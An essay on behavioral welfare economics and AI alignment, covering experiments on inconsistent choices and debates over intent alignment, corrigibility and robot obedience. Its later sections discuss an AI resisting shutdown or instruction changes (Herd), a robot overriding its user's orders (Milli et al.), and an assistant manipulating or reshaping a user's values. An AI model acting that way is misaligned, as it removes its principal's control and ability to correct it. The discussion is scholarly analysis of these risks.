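When a person's choices conflict, an analyst could set them aside and look at how the outcomes turn out for that person. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a decision, from experienced utility, how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, used "utility" in the second sense. Kahneman and his coauthors propose measuring experience as it happens and combining the measurements into a total.

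Simply asking people afterward is unreliable because they make systematic errors when they look back, which can lead them to prefer an option that is worse in every respect. For instance, a patient might remember a painful procedure as milder if it ended with a few extra minutes of lesser pain, and so choose the longer procedure next time. People also make errors when they look ahead. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, note that people underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are attending to. Choices based on such forecasts may be a poor guide to how people will feel.

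But measuring each moment doesn't show how to weigh one moment against another. Bernheim makes this objection to studies that send people messages during the day asking how they feel. Suppose the replies showed that the man's task feels like −10 today and +14 tomorrow. Adding the two gives +4, the same answer as the long-run criterion. Anyone who thinks today deserves more weight than tomorrow will reject the sum for the same reason they reject the criterion.

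Happiness scores are also hard to compare. Bernheim's colostomy patients report ordinary happiness but would often pay a great deal to reverse the operation. They may be using the middle of a 1-to-7 scale for whatever has become normal for them. A patient who answers 5 before and after the operation may feel the same, or may feel much worse and have lowered the standard for a 5. Without further assumptions, even perfect data on the answers can't show which explanation is right.

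In pilot surveys that Bernheim ran with James Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 out of 7, though many gave such ratings when describing the past. Bernheim and Andreoni also asked one random group how happy they would feel after some misfortune, and another how they would *answer* a survey question about their happiness after the same misfortune. The second group gave higher numbers. Apparently people expect to overstate their happiness in surveys.

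Bernheim would still use such reports, but as evidence of what people would choose if they knew what was coming. If people who move far from work are less happy than they expected, their reports may help an economist predict where they would have lived had they known how the commute would affect them. The economist then doesn't have to decide whether happiness or life satisfaction is the right measure of well-being, and can use answers about both to improve the prediction.

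### Combining feelings with choices

Predicting choices doesn't help when the act of choosing changes how people feel, as with the man who splits a prize equally because he would feel guilty keeping it. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky developed a method for such cases in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (2024, revised 2025). They ask people what they would feel under each option, estimate from their choices how much each feeling matters to them, and apply those weights to situations in which someone else chooses.

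Suppose, using invented numbers, that the man's choices show that a point of guilt matters twice as much to him as a point of satisfaction with the money.

| | Satisfaction | Guilt | Value (satisfaction − 2 × guilt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| He splits the prize equally | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| He keeps everything | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Someone else gives him everything | 9 | 0 | 9 |

He will always split the prize, but he would be best off if someone else gave him all of it.

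The researchers tested the method in an online experiment in which people divided money with a partner. Sometimes the participant chose the division, sometimes a computer did, and sometimes the participant could quietly opt out of choosing. Participants were better off with a given division when the computer picked it without showing them the alternative than when they picked it themselves. The difference was larger for unequal divisions. An analyst who relied only on choices would therefore overestimate how much people gain from an equal division, and could conclude that they wanted a planner to impose one when they would prefer the unequal division. Just knowing that they could have had more money also made participants worse off.

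Reported happiness and satisfaction didn't solve the problem either. They ranked the bundles of feelings differently from the weights implied by people's choices, and other feelings helped predict choices even after the researchers accounted for happiness and satisfaction. The method depends on those weights staying the same when someone else chooses. The researchers found the weights were stable across the kinds of decision they tested, including the option to opt out.

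This improves on using either kind of evidence alone, but it doesn't settle the dispute about the man's task. His choices yesterday and today would imply different weights for today's effort, so an analyst would still have to decide which day's choices to estimate the weights from.

The same researchers surveyed people about measures to strengthen their self-control, such as higher penalties for withdrawing retirement savings early. People expected to feel better and benefit more if the measures were voluntary than if they were mandatory. A participant in the phone experiment who would pay $4.20 to set her own limits might therefore benefit much less from the same limits if someone else imposed them.

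## Whether people accept the correction when shown their inconsistency

When a person's judgments conflict, a planner might avoid picking between them by pointing out the conflict and letting the person resolve it. People should want to revise inconsistent choices once they see that they conflict if the choices are mistakes, but should stand by both if both reflect something they care about. Researchers have tested this mainly with gambles, because economists have a precise theory of which choices between gambles are consistent.

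### Four gambles and a hundred lottery tickets

The best-known inconsistency of this kind is the Allais paradox, named after the French economist Maurice Allais. In the version that Infante and colleagues take from the statistician Leonard Savage, a person chooses between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4:

- Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain.
- Gamble 2 gives a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing.
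- Gamble 3 gives an 11 percent chance of $500,000, and otherwise nothing.
- Gamble 4 gives a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose Gambles 1 and 4, which expected utility theory rules out. Let *u* be the value of $500,000 to someone, let *v* be the value of $2.5 million, and let winning nothing have a value of 0. Choosing Gamble 1 means *u* > 0.10*v* + 0.89*u*, or 0.11*u* > 0.10*v*. Choosing Gamble 4 means 0.10*v* > 0.11*u*. A consistent person would choose either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4, but the theory doesn't determine which.

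Savage first chose Gambles 1 and 4, although this broke the axioms he had proposed for rational choice. He then redescribed each gamble as a lottery in which one of a hundred tickets is drawn to determine the prize.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
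| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2.5 million | Nothing |

Savage ignored tickets 12 to 100 because, in each choice, they pay the same under both gambles. Without those tickets, Gamble 1 is the same as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 is the same as Gamble 4. Both choices then depend on whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of winning $2.5 million. He would not, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He still felt drawn to his first answers, but he concluded that he had "corrected an error" by switching.

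Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with settling the matter this way, but they deny that it uncovered what Savage had preferred all along. He couldn't tell from the table which answer to change, so he asked himself a new question and trusted his answer to it more than his earlier ones. One of the options in the new question is a certain prize, and certainty is a large part of what makes Gamble 1 attractive. Someone who started from Gambles 3 and 4, where both options will probably pay nothing, might have decided that the bigger prize was worth the slightly lower chance and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, which would have made their choices just as consistent as Savage's.

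Savage was also an unusual subject, since he was bringing his choices into line with his own theory.

### Arguments for both sides

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked 29 people to choose between gambles like Allais's, read an argument against their choices, and then choose again. Those who had broken Savage's axiom read a case for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read a case for breaking it. Few people changed their answers, and breaking the axiom remained the most common pattern. But the sample was very small and the gambles were for imaginary money.

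Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) note in *Reconsidering mistakes* that two larger experiments have since confirmed the result. In one, 147 participants in Germany could win real money. About 41 percent broke the axiom before they read an argument and about 41 percent did so afterward, but many individuals had changed their minds. Of the 60 people who had broken the axiom, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's argument, and 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it broke it after reading Allais's.

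A researcher who presented only Savage's argument would have concluded that most violations were errors. Since Allais's argument also persuaded many people, changing one's mind after hearing only one side is weak evidence that the original choice was a mistake.

Reflection did seem to reduce violations of the axiom in the direction opposite to Allais's, where people choose 2 and 3, for which there is no obvious argument. At first these were about as common as violations in Allais's direction, but after reading the arguments, only 11 people broke the axiom this way, compared with 50 in Allais's direction. We would expect roughly this pattern if some violations are careless and others have a reason, although nobody in the experiment read a defense of choosing 2 and 3.

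### Asking people which rules they want to follow

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried to base the argument for consistency on what participants themselves wanted. They first asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. The rules included transitivity and independence. Transitivity requires a person who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C. Independence requires that mixing the same third gamble into two options not change which one a person prefers. Participants saw the rules as diagrams in which colored circles stood for unknown gambles. If they selected a rule, it could be used to make a choice for them that determined their pay.

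Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each axiom, to find out whether people would accept any rule an experimenter offered. The opposite of transitivity, for instance, would give C to a person who preferred A to B and B to C. On average, about 85 percent of people selected each real axiom and about 10 percent selected its opposite.

Participants then made 33 choices from sets of two or three gambles, which the researchers had picked because people often violate the axioms when choosing among them. Those who had selected an axiom as one they wanted to follow broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had not selected it, a difference that could be due to chance.

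Finally, the researchers showed participants each conflict between their choices and a rule they had selected. People could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. The table shows the results, along with those from a simpler online experiment with 500 people that focused on independence. A few people made other changes, so the columns don't quite add up to 100.

| | All six axioms, laboratory | Independence, laboratory | Independence, online | Opposite of independence, online |
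|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of conflicts | 468 | 96 | 471 | 216 |
| Changed choices to fit the rule | 47% | 34% | 31% | 31% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 16% | 24% | 22% |
| Left the conflict | 37% | 47% | 40% | 41% |

The first column is good evidence for preference purification. People had picked the rules themselves, and when their choices conflicted with a rule, they changed the choices more than three times as often as they dropped the rule. But the last two columns make it harder to apply this conclusion to the Allais paradox. Online, people were just as willing to change their choices to fit a senseless rule as to fit independence. The comparison is imperfect, because people who selected the senseless rule tended to understand the task less well. Even so, confusion or a wish to go along with the experimenter could explain much of the revision in both groups.

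Online participants with above-average scores on puzzles that reward reflection sided with independence less often than those with below-average scores. The high scorers changed their choices in 27 percent of conflicts and dropped the rule in 30 percent, while the low scorers changed their choices in 36 percent and dropped the rule in 17 percent. If careful thought led people to accept independence, we would expect the opposite pattern. One participant remarked that the inconsistent choices were "the ones that troubled me most to choose." Such a person may be using the rule to settle a close decision rather than to recall what they wanted.

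People may also leave a conflict in place because they are tired, rather than because they stand by both choices. In a version of the experiment that charged people $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, participants had more conflicts to review. The share they left unresolved rose from 33 percent at the first opportunity to 65 percent at the last, probably because many of them were tired.

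### Which rules people return to

Bayle and colleagues reanalyzed the laboratory data so that people with many violations no longer counted for more than others. They also compared each axiom with its opposite. People were clearly more willing to revise their choices to follow the axiom than to follow its opposite in only two of the six cases, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The latter requires a person who picks A from A, B and C to also pick A when only A and B are available. For some of the other axioms, very few people had selected and broken the opposite rule, so the data can't rule out a difference.

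In March 2025, an online experiment with 451 Americans repeated the test of irrelevant alternatives. People who had broken the rule changed their choices to fit it in 21 percent of cases on average, compared with 7 percent for the opposite rule. This supports Nielsen and Rehbeck's finding for that axiom, though the effect was much smaller than in the laboratory. However, 51 percent of participants had selected the opposite rule, which suggests that many of them hadn't understood what they were selecting.

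Bayle and colleagues suggest two reasons why people rarely correct violations of independence. People may reject the axiom, or it may be too complicated for them to see that they have broken it. The difference matters to a planner because a person who can't follow the explanation might still want someone to correct the choice, while a person who understands the axiom and rejects it would not.

### Reasons to break a rule

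Rules like these look more attractive when nobody mentions a reason to break them. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, used gambles where such a reason is easy to see. In one of them, a computer draws a number from 1 to 100:

| | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

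Both gambles give a 20 percent chance of €30, but A gives a 42 percent chance of €9 and B only 38 percent, so choosing B is an error by the usual standard. But if the number 90 comes up, a person who chose A gets nothing and knows that B would have paid €30. Someone who hates that kind of regret may prefer B.

Herweg and colleagues ran their main experiment with 237 people in Bonn. They left out the senseless rules, which may have made the real ones look better by comparison, and called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a "rule". They also let all participants review all their choices, whether or not a participant had broken an axiom they endorsed.

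Far fewer people endorsed some of the axioms under these conditions. The difference was largest for branch independence, the principle that allowed Savage to ignore tickets 12 to 100. Under this axiom, if two gambles share the same chance of the same prize, changing that prize must not affect which gamble a person prefers. About 82 percent of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants selected it, but only 40 percent of those in Bonn did.

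Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and changing their choices to fit it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. Of the violations that clearly fit one category, about 70 percent were intentional and 30 percent were mistakes. The two were about equally common only for the axiom that rules out Gamble B.

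These figures support the critics of purification, but they probably overstate how many people considered the axiom and rejected it. A participant who didn't understand an axiom, declined it, broke it and then changed nothing would count as breaking it intentionally. Nielsen and Rehbeck's approach has the opposite weakness, because they offered revisions only to people who had already endorsed the rule. In both cases, the share of violations that look like mistakes depends heavily on the experiment's design.

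### The same retirement plan drawn in different ways

People accept correction more readily when the inconsistency is easy to see. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary investments for retirement. In one version, a student could choose between $72,000 a year to spend and an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000. The researchers presented such decisions in seven formats. A student might see a plan as a tree of successive chances in one format and as a list of final outcomes in another.

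When a student's answers differed between two formats, the researchers showed both on one screen and asked whether it made sense for them to be the same or different. Students could change one answer, both or neither. Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, inconsistencies fell from 22.4 to 8.4 percent of those possible, and cycles in their preferences fell from 38.1 to 5.3 percent of possible cases.

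The researchers also asked students to reconsider some pairs of answers that were already consistent. Students changed only 1.9 percent of these, compared with 46 percent of the inconsistent ones, so they weren't just changing answers whenever someone asked. Still, being asked whether two different answers make sense may lead students to think they don't. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that any procedure of this kind puts some pressure on people.

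Students showed no sign of having become more or less willing to take risks overall, though the estimates were imprecise. The revisions seem to have removed scattered errors rather than pushed everyone toward one kind of investment. This is some of the best evidence for purification, because it suggests that many students had a fairly stable attitude to risk that the different formats had obscured.

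There was one exception, where students did not become more consistent even after repeated chances to reconsider. Some chose differently depending on whether the screen also showed what might have happened earlier in life. For example, a 50-year-old deciding between $72,000 and the gamble might see, in gray, that with better luck they would have been choosing between much larger sums. If people see both versions together and still want what might have been to affect their choice, an economist has a reason to treat it as part of the option instead of as a frame.

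### Telling people what a light bulb costs to run

Economists can also give people facts, without pointing out any inconsistency, and see whether their choices change. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, did this with compact fluorescent light bulbs, which cost more than traditional bulbs but last longer and use much less electricity. In an online experiment, people chose between the two types at various prices. Some then learned about running costs and lifetimes, and everyone chose again. The information raised what people would pay for the fluorescent bulb by about $2.30 on average. In a separate in-store experiment, information had no clear effect on what shoppers bought.

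To estimate welfare, Allcott and Taubinsky treat the informed choice as correct, so the change in what a person will pay measures the size of the mistake. Suppose an efficient bulb costs $2 more than a traditional one. Ann would pay $1 extra for the efficient bulb before getting the information and $3 extra afterward. If nobody informs her, she buys the traditional bulb and loses $1 of value. Ben dislikes the light from efficient bulbs and would buy one only if it were $3 cheaper than a traditional bulb, or $1 cheaper once he knew the facts. A ban on traditional bulbs would help Ann by $1 but cost Ben $3, since he would pay $2 more for a bulb that is worth $1 less to him.

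A subsidy can help Ann without hurting Ben. With a subsidy of *s*, the efficient bulb costs shoppers 2 − *s* dollars more, so a shopper who is only just persuaded to buy it values it at that amount. If knowing the facts would raise this shopper's valuation by *b*, the bulb is really worth 2 − *s* + *b*. It still costs $2 more to supply, so the net gain is *b* − *s*. Ignoring pollution and the cost of raising taxes, the government should increase the subsidy until it equals the average mistake among shoppers on the edge of buying. Ann's and Ben's mistakes are both $2, so a $2 subsidy would lead Ann to switch and leave Ben with his old bulb. Allcott and Taubinsky conclude that moderate subsidies may make people better off, but that poor information and inattention alone don't justify a ban.

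This is a better case for correction than the Allais paradox, because a person can be plainly wrong about an electricity bill. But information can raise valuations without correcting a belief, as the exhortations about compound interest did in the financial education experiment. People may have guessed which bulb the researchers favored, or thought so much about money that they forgot the quality of the light. The researchers could check by asking people beforehand how much they expect to save. If the information works by correcting beliefs, it should raise the valuations of people who underestimated the savings and lower those of people who overestimated them, whereas deference to the researchers would raise both.

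### How to tell a corrected error from a new answer

The case for purification is strongest where people return to a simple rule such as transitivity, or give the same answer once they see that two pictures show the same investment. The critics are more convincing on independence, because many people keep violating it and an argument against it can be as persuasive as one for it. But even people who become more consistent may be forming a preference rather than discovering one, as SuperReasoner would by settling on a ranking of cake and fruit.

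Researchers could separate these possibilities by randomly dividing people who chose Gambles 1 and 4 into two groups. One would reconsider with Savage's question about a certain $500,000. The other would see the same table of tickets but start from a question in which both gambles will probably pay nothing. If people had a settled preference that their first answers hid, about the same share of each group should end up with Gambles 1 and 3. If most of the first group settled on 1 and 3 and most of the second on 2 and 4, those people would be consistent, but the question they started from would have determined their preferences. Nielsen and Rehbeck can't settle this with their data, because they chose their gambles to provoke violations and didn't design the experiment to study the direction of revisions.

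Deference to the researchers is easier to test. Researchers could give people equally good arguments for revising their choices and for keeping them, then have them choose between new gambles a few weeks later, without a reminder of the rule. People who had recognized an error should avoid it in the new choices, while those who only wanted to please the researchers would probably return to their old pattern.

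It would also help to have people apply the rule to an unfamiliar case before they decide whether to revise. Someone who applies it incorrectly may have kept Gambles 1 and 4 out of confusion. But if a person applies it correctly and still wants both gambles, a planner who changes one of those choices can't claim to be following that person's judgment.

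## Whether serving one person's intentions avoids the problem

An AI assistant might avoid having to tell mistakes from preferences by never correcting anyone. Some AI researchers think it could try to do what one person wants, and that such an assistant would be easier to build than a system with a full account of human values. Developers would only have to specify whose wishes the assistant should follow, and that person would supply the values.

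### The case for pointing at a person

In 2018, Christiano defined an AI system as aligned with someone if it is trying to do what that person wants. Christiano called this property "intent alignment" in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about risks from AI. An assistant that buys a woman apples, mistakenly thinking she prefers them to oranges, is still aligned with her because it is trying to serve her tastes.

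This goal may also make such mistakes less dangerous. In a 2017 essay, *Corrigibility*, Christiano argues that an assistant can serve people's short-term preferences without understanding their values accurately. It needs to know very little about a person to predict that she wants it to stop when she presses the off button, that she doesn't want it to lie to her, and that she would like it to understand her better. But if a system acted on its own estimate of her long-term values, and that estimate differed even slightly from the conclusions she would reach herself, it would have a reason to resist her corrections.

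Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, also thinks following instructions leaves more room for error. An AI that pursued long-term goals as hard as it could and accepted no correction would need almost exactly the right goals. One that follows instructions safely only has to behave well enough in the situations it meets, much as image-recognition software can be reliable without seeing pictures as people do. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), likewise believes developers can build AI that follows both the words and the intent of instructions.

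These arguments are persuasive about lies and off buttons, because a person's own preferences about those rarely conflict. They are less helpful when those preferences do conflict, as with a woman who wants fruit when asked after lunch but chocolate when asked at five.

### Which billionaire?

In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Armstrong imagines a valet whose ageing billionaire employer is deciding how to divide his fortune among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums but won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could sway him by putting certain pictures on top. The billionaire claims to care only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery, which complicates the seemingly obvious answer of making a representative selection. The billionaire might also be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, but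 be badly mistaken about what he was like then. The valet could then try to keep the present man in control, or the man he used to be, or the man he thinks he used to be.

An assistant that serves one person's intentions still has to decide which to follow when that person's instructions, choices and later judgments conflict. It can't learn this from the person's behavior because, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, that behavior fits any account of what the person wants. It therefore needs a standard for what counts as a mistake, and that standard contains values the person didn't supply.

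The premise about conflict is true of some requests but probably not of most. *Intent alignment seems incoherent* (2025) argues that people have no unified intent for an AI to follow. Seth Herd, who has written several essays in favor of AI that follows instructions, agreed in a reply that people have few long-term intentions. Herd proposes only that an AI do what a person meant by a particular instruction. The original essay objects that even a short instruction leaves open how much to do, how far to go and what to give up for it, and that the answer to a clarifying question will be ambiguous too. This ambiguity is real but often harmless. If the woman asks for "some fruit," a caterer can fill the order in many ways that would suit her.

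When instructions conflict, the assistant has to choose between them, since fruit will arrive if it ignores the new order. But it can follow one instruction without judging the other to be a mistake. A bank acts on a customer's latest instruction because it is the customer's money, and needs no opinion about whether the change was wise. An assistant could treat the five o'clock order the same way. Having to choose between instructions therefore does not show, as the general argument assumes, that the assistant needs a standard of error. It needs one only if it departs from what she tells it, or acts when she has told it nothing.

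The theorem about behavior is also less of an obstacle if we make the uncontroversial assumption that people usually mean what they say. How much the argument proves therefore depends on how controversial the assistant's other assumptions have to be.

### A standard of error smaller than a theory of the good

Defenders of intent alignment can keep those assumptions modest by having the assistant follow instructions as given and correct only factual misunderstandings. Suppose the woman wrongly believes that some chocolate bars contain no nuts, and orders them for a meeting with a colleague who has a nut allergy. The assistant can tell her about the nuts without judging whether chocolate is better than fruit.

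Like Bernheim's analyst, it has to judge which facts matter to her, but that takes much less than a theory of what makes her life go well. A proofreader can likewise correct a novel's spelling without a theory of good fiction, but must sometimes judge whether the novelist misspelled a word on purpose.

People also serve one another without any such theory. A secretary who has never studied moral philosophy knows without being told that "book the cheapest flight" probably doesn't mean one that requires sleeping in an airport. A system trained on a great deal of human writing could learn the same thing. This is a strong reply to the claim that developers must solve ethics before they can build a useful assistant.

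But the secretary does have a standard for what counts as a mistake, based on assumptions about money and tiredness that most employers share. When people don't share the relevant assumptions, human helpers struggle too. Even an experienced valet would not know which version of the billionaire to serve.

### Asking the person, or taking orders literally

The assistant could ask her what to do and accept her answer, but that answer would be another choice made in a frame, as Bernheim and Rangel saw. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. For example, more people favor a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear the equivalent figure for deaths.

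A very capable assistant could influence a user through much more than its wording. Armstrong argues that a list of forbidden tricks would be useless if an AI could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour of conversation. In the discussion of *The limits of corrigibility*, Christiano replied that what matters is what the AI is trying to do. A user can ask what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it admits that it is trying to change the user's values, the user can tell it to stop. If it hides this, it is lying, which is a much more obvious failure. Rohin Shah made a similar point about an AI that helps a billionaire choose a charity. It would be wrong for the AI to draw attention to administrative costs because they make charities easier for it to compare, but acceptable to do so because it has noticed that the billionaire is frugal.

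These replies deal well with hidden motives, but they don't help when an honest assistant unintentionally affects the answer through the wording of the question, as any wording may. Asking is still useful because the woman can give a reason that her order doesn't reveal, such as that her colleagues never eat the fruit. But the assistant has to decide when to ask, and what to do if she would answer differently an hour later.

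Taking orders literally doesn't avoid such decisions either. Herd's *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025) points out that an AI whose main goal is to carry out the latest instruction has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that instruction. If its main goal is instead to follow the *next* instruction, it has a reason to avoid being shut down, because shutdown would stop it from receiving one. Herd suggests ranking the goals so that shutting down when told to comes first, staying open to new instructions second, and carrying out the latest instruction third. He admits this feels like a clumsy hack, but still thinks following instructions is probably an easier goal to build into an AI than human values.

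Any such ranking also determines which of a person's choices count. Suppose the woman says after lunch, "Bring fruit, and don't let me change my mind this afternoon." If the assistant always follows the newest instruction, it can't give her the limit she asked for, though many participants in the phone experiment used limits they couldn't immediately override. If it holds her to the lunchtime order, it refuses a clear later instruction from the person it serves. Either policy may be reasonable, but each favors one of her two judgments over the other.

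### When disobedience helps

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out when a robot that infers what a person wants does better than one that always obeys. In their model, a person knows what she wants and repeatedly gives orders to a robot, which can learn only from those orders. She is more likely to give an order the better it is for her, but she sometimes slips. If *Q*(*a*) is the value to her of action *a*, she orders it with a probability proportional to

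> exp(*Q*(*a*)/*β*),

where a higher *β* makes her orders more random.

Suppose fruit is always better for her than chocolate by 1 unit, and *β* is 1. She will then order fruit about 73 percent of the time and chocolate, by mistake, about 27 percent of the time. An obedient robot brings chocolate whenever she orders it. A robot that has seen enough orders to infer that fruit is better for her will always bring fruit, which gains her an average of 0.27 units per order over the obedient robot.

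Milli and colleagues prove that, if the robot has the right model of the person, the best policy is never worse on average than blind obedience, and is identical to it only if the person never errs. The more mistakes she makes, the more she eventually gains from a robot that can disobey, although the robot learns more slowly from her orders. In the long run, the robot follows an order only when that order is the best one.

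But the robot's model may be wrong. Suppose the woman orders chocolate on exactly the days when a colleague who can't eat fruit is coming, and chocolate is then better by 1 unit. A robot whose model leaves out the colleague will mistake these orders for slips and bring fruit. If these orders make up 27 percent of her total, the robot now does worse than an obedient one by an average of 0.27 units per order.

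Milli and colleagues found the same danger in simulations, where robots whose models lacked some of the features the person cared about could do worse than obedient ones. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features still did better than obedient ones, and they obeyed more often than robots with the correct model. Milli and colleagues therefore recommended including too many features rather than too few. They also proposed a test in which the robot obeys for a trial period and checks whether each order, taken separately, makes sense under its model. If orders often don't, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying.

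This is a good argument against overconfident robots, but it assumes that people's mistakes are random. Suppose the woman always orders fruit after lunch and chocolate at five, and orders equally often at both times. A robot that ignores the hour will infer that she likes the two about equally, while one that includes the hour among the things she may care about will infer that her wants depend on when she orders, and obey every time. Someone still has to decide whether the hour is only a frame, because that determines which robot to build.

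### Standards for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers should stop treating preferences as the target of alignment. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, and sometimes have no preference between two options. Matching preferences can still work for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people readily weigh quality against cost. It is much less clear what matching preferences means for an assistant that helps someone for years, because the person's preferences will change.

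An assistant could aim for what the person would want with more information and reflection. This works if preferences change only because people learn. But someone may take up an art form to appreciate it better, or come to accept an oppressive situation, and the new preferences need not be better informed than the old ones. Adding up a person's preferences at different times doesn't help until someone decides how much weight to give each time.

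Instead, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It respects the person's values, which can take priority over immediate requests, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also considers other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that some current training already works this way, since developers ask people to judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they personally want it.

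This approach is more candid than claiming that the assistant only does what its user wants, and people can dispute a published standard more easily than a hidden one. But anyone who takes it accepts the critics' main point, that an assistant needs values its user hasn't supplied. It also leaves hard cases unresolved. If the woman values her health, respecting her values may mean choosing the fruit, while respecting her immediate choice means choosing the chocolate.

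### When the assistant changes what the person wants

So far, the woman's conflicting wants have come from her and not from the assistant. Now suppose the assistant suggests how she might spend her evenings, and a month of its suggestions changes her tastes. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Her preferences | Value of reading | Value of watching videos |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 4 |
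| After a month of video suggestions | 2 | 9 |

If the assistant tries to maximize how much she values her evenings at the time, it will suggest videos, because she will eventually value them at 9. By her original preferences, she has given up evenings worth 6 for evenings worth 4, but by her new preferences, she has gained 7. She would approve of her evenings both before and after the change, so her approval doesn't show whether the change was good for her.

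*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that personalized assistants aim to satisfy the preferences they currently infer, which ignores how people change. It also describes a 2024 model by Carroll and colleagues that includes changes in a person's preferences and the AI's influence on them. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) argues that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create, which makes people's choices weaker evidence of their welfare.

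Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, rather than just satisfy those preferences. They want the changes to be free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection by the people affected. But the woman might reject the change when she reflects beforehand and endorse it afterward, so this criterion also needs a rule for which of her judgments counts.

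An assistant could have this kind of influence even if nobody intended it. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people interact with AI assistants that expressed various opinions and personality traits. People consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and found them more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Developers who give people the assistants they like may therefore give them ones that confirm what they already think. The experiment doesn't show how months of agreement would change what someone wants.

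Good changes would be hard to tell from bad ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people's moral decisions over several sessions. Two groups became more predictable and relied on fewer considerations in later sessions. This could mean that they had stopped thinking about all the information, in which case an AI should probably follow their earlier decisions, or that they had worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones.

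The researcher Wei Dai raised this problem with Christiano in the same discussion of Armstrong's essay. An honest AI might overrate certain kinds of moral argument, present them very clearly and convince its user of something false. If it then serves the user's current values, it has no reason to undo the change. Christiano agreed that the AI should serve the current user, but wanted it to influence people's values only in ways they want. Dai replied that people often have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change, so the AI's own tendencies could largely determine the outcome.

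Christiano accepted that these questions are open, but considered them less urgent than getting AI systems to try to help at all. He also suggested that AI may change people's values less than schooling, new kinds of work and weaker family ties have over the past few centuries. That may be right, but a personal assistant that learns from its user's choices, unlike a school, may treat the preferences it has changed as evidence that it is serving her well.

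## How an AI assistant could handle a choice that looks like an error

A 57-year-old man keeps $500,000 of retirement savings in a stock market fund. His AI assistant can trade for him, and he tells it never to let him sell everything after a crash, whatever he says at the time. A month later the market falls by 20 percent, reducing his savings to $400,000, and he tells the assistant to sell everything today.

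The man is the assistant's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts, and he has given it two clear instructions that it can't both follow. He could have any of these reasons for wanting to sell:

- He has misread a letter about the fund's yearly fee. He thinks it is going up to 2.5 percent, or $10,000 a year, but it is going up to 0.25 percent, or $1,000.
- He is panicking. He has his facts right, but he has been watching the news for three days and can't sleep.
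- His goal has changed. His wife is seriously ill, and he now plans to retire next year instead of in ten years, so he can't wait for the market to recover.

Economists developed their views of mistakes mainly to judge policies, so applying them to an assistant takes some interpretation. The table shows what an assistant following each view would do.

| | Misread fee | Panic | Changed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
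| Bernheim and Rangel's choice relation, P\* | Discard today's order and hold | No ranking, because he has chosen both | Sell |
| Preference purification | Hold, if he would hold knowing the fee | Hold, if panic is a lapse of self-control | Sell |
| Bernheim's test for misunderstanding | Correct him and let him choose again | No ranking, unless fear has given him a false belief | Sell |
| Sugden's approach | Tell him the fee and let him choose again | Sell, if he still asks | Sell |

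All four views allow for correcting the fee, though they differ on whether he has to choose again. Under all four, he should also be able to sell if his goal has changed. Even under P\*, the earlier ban need not count as a contrary choice, because it concerned savings he wouldn't touch for ten years, and keeping the fund now means something different for him.

They disagree about panic, where no fact is in dispute. The last entry in that column is the least certain, since Sugden concedes that his work offers little on people who want to restrict their own options. But the man types the same order in all three cases, so an assistant's more immediate problem is telling them apart.

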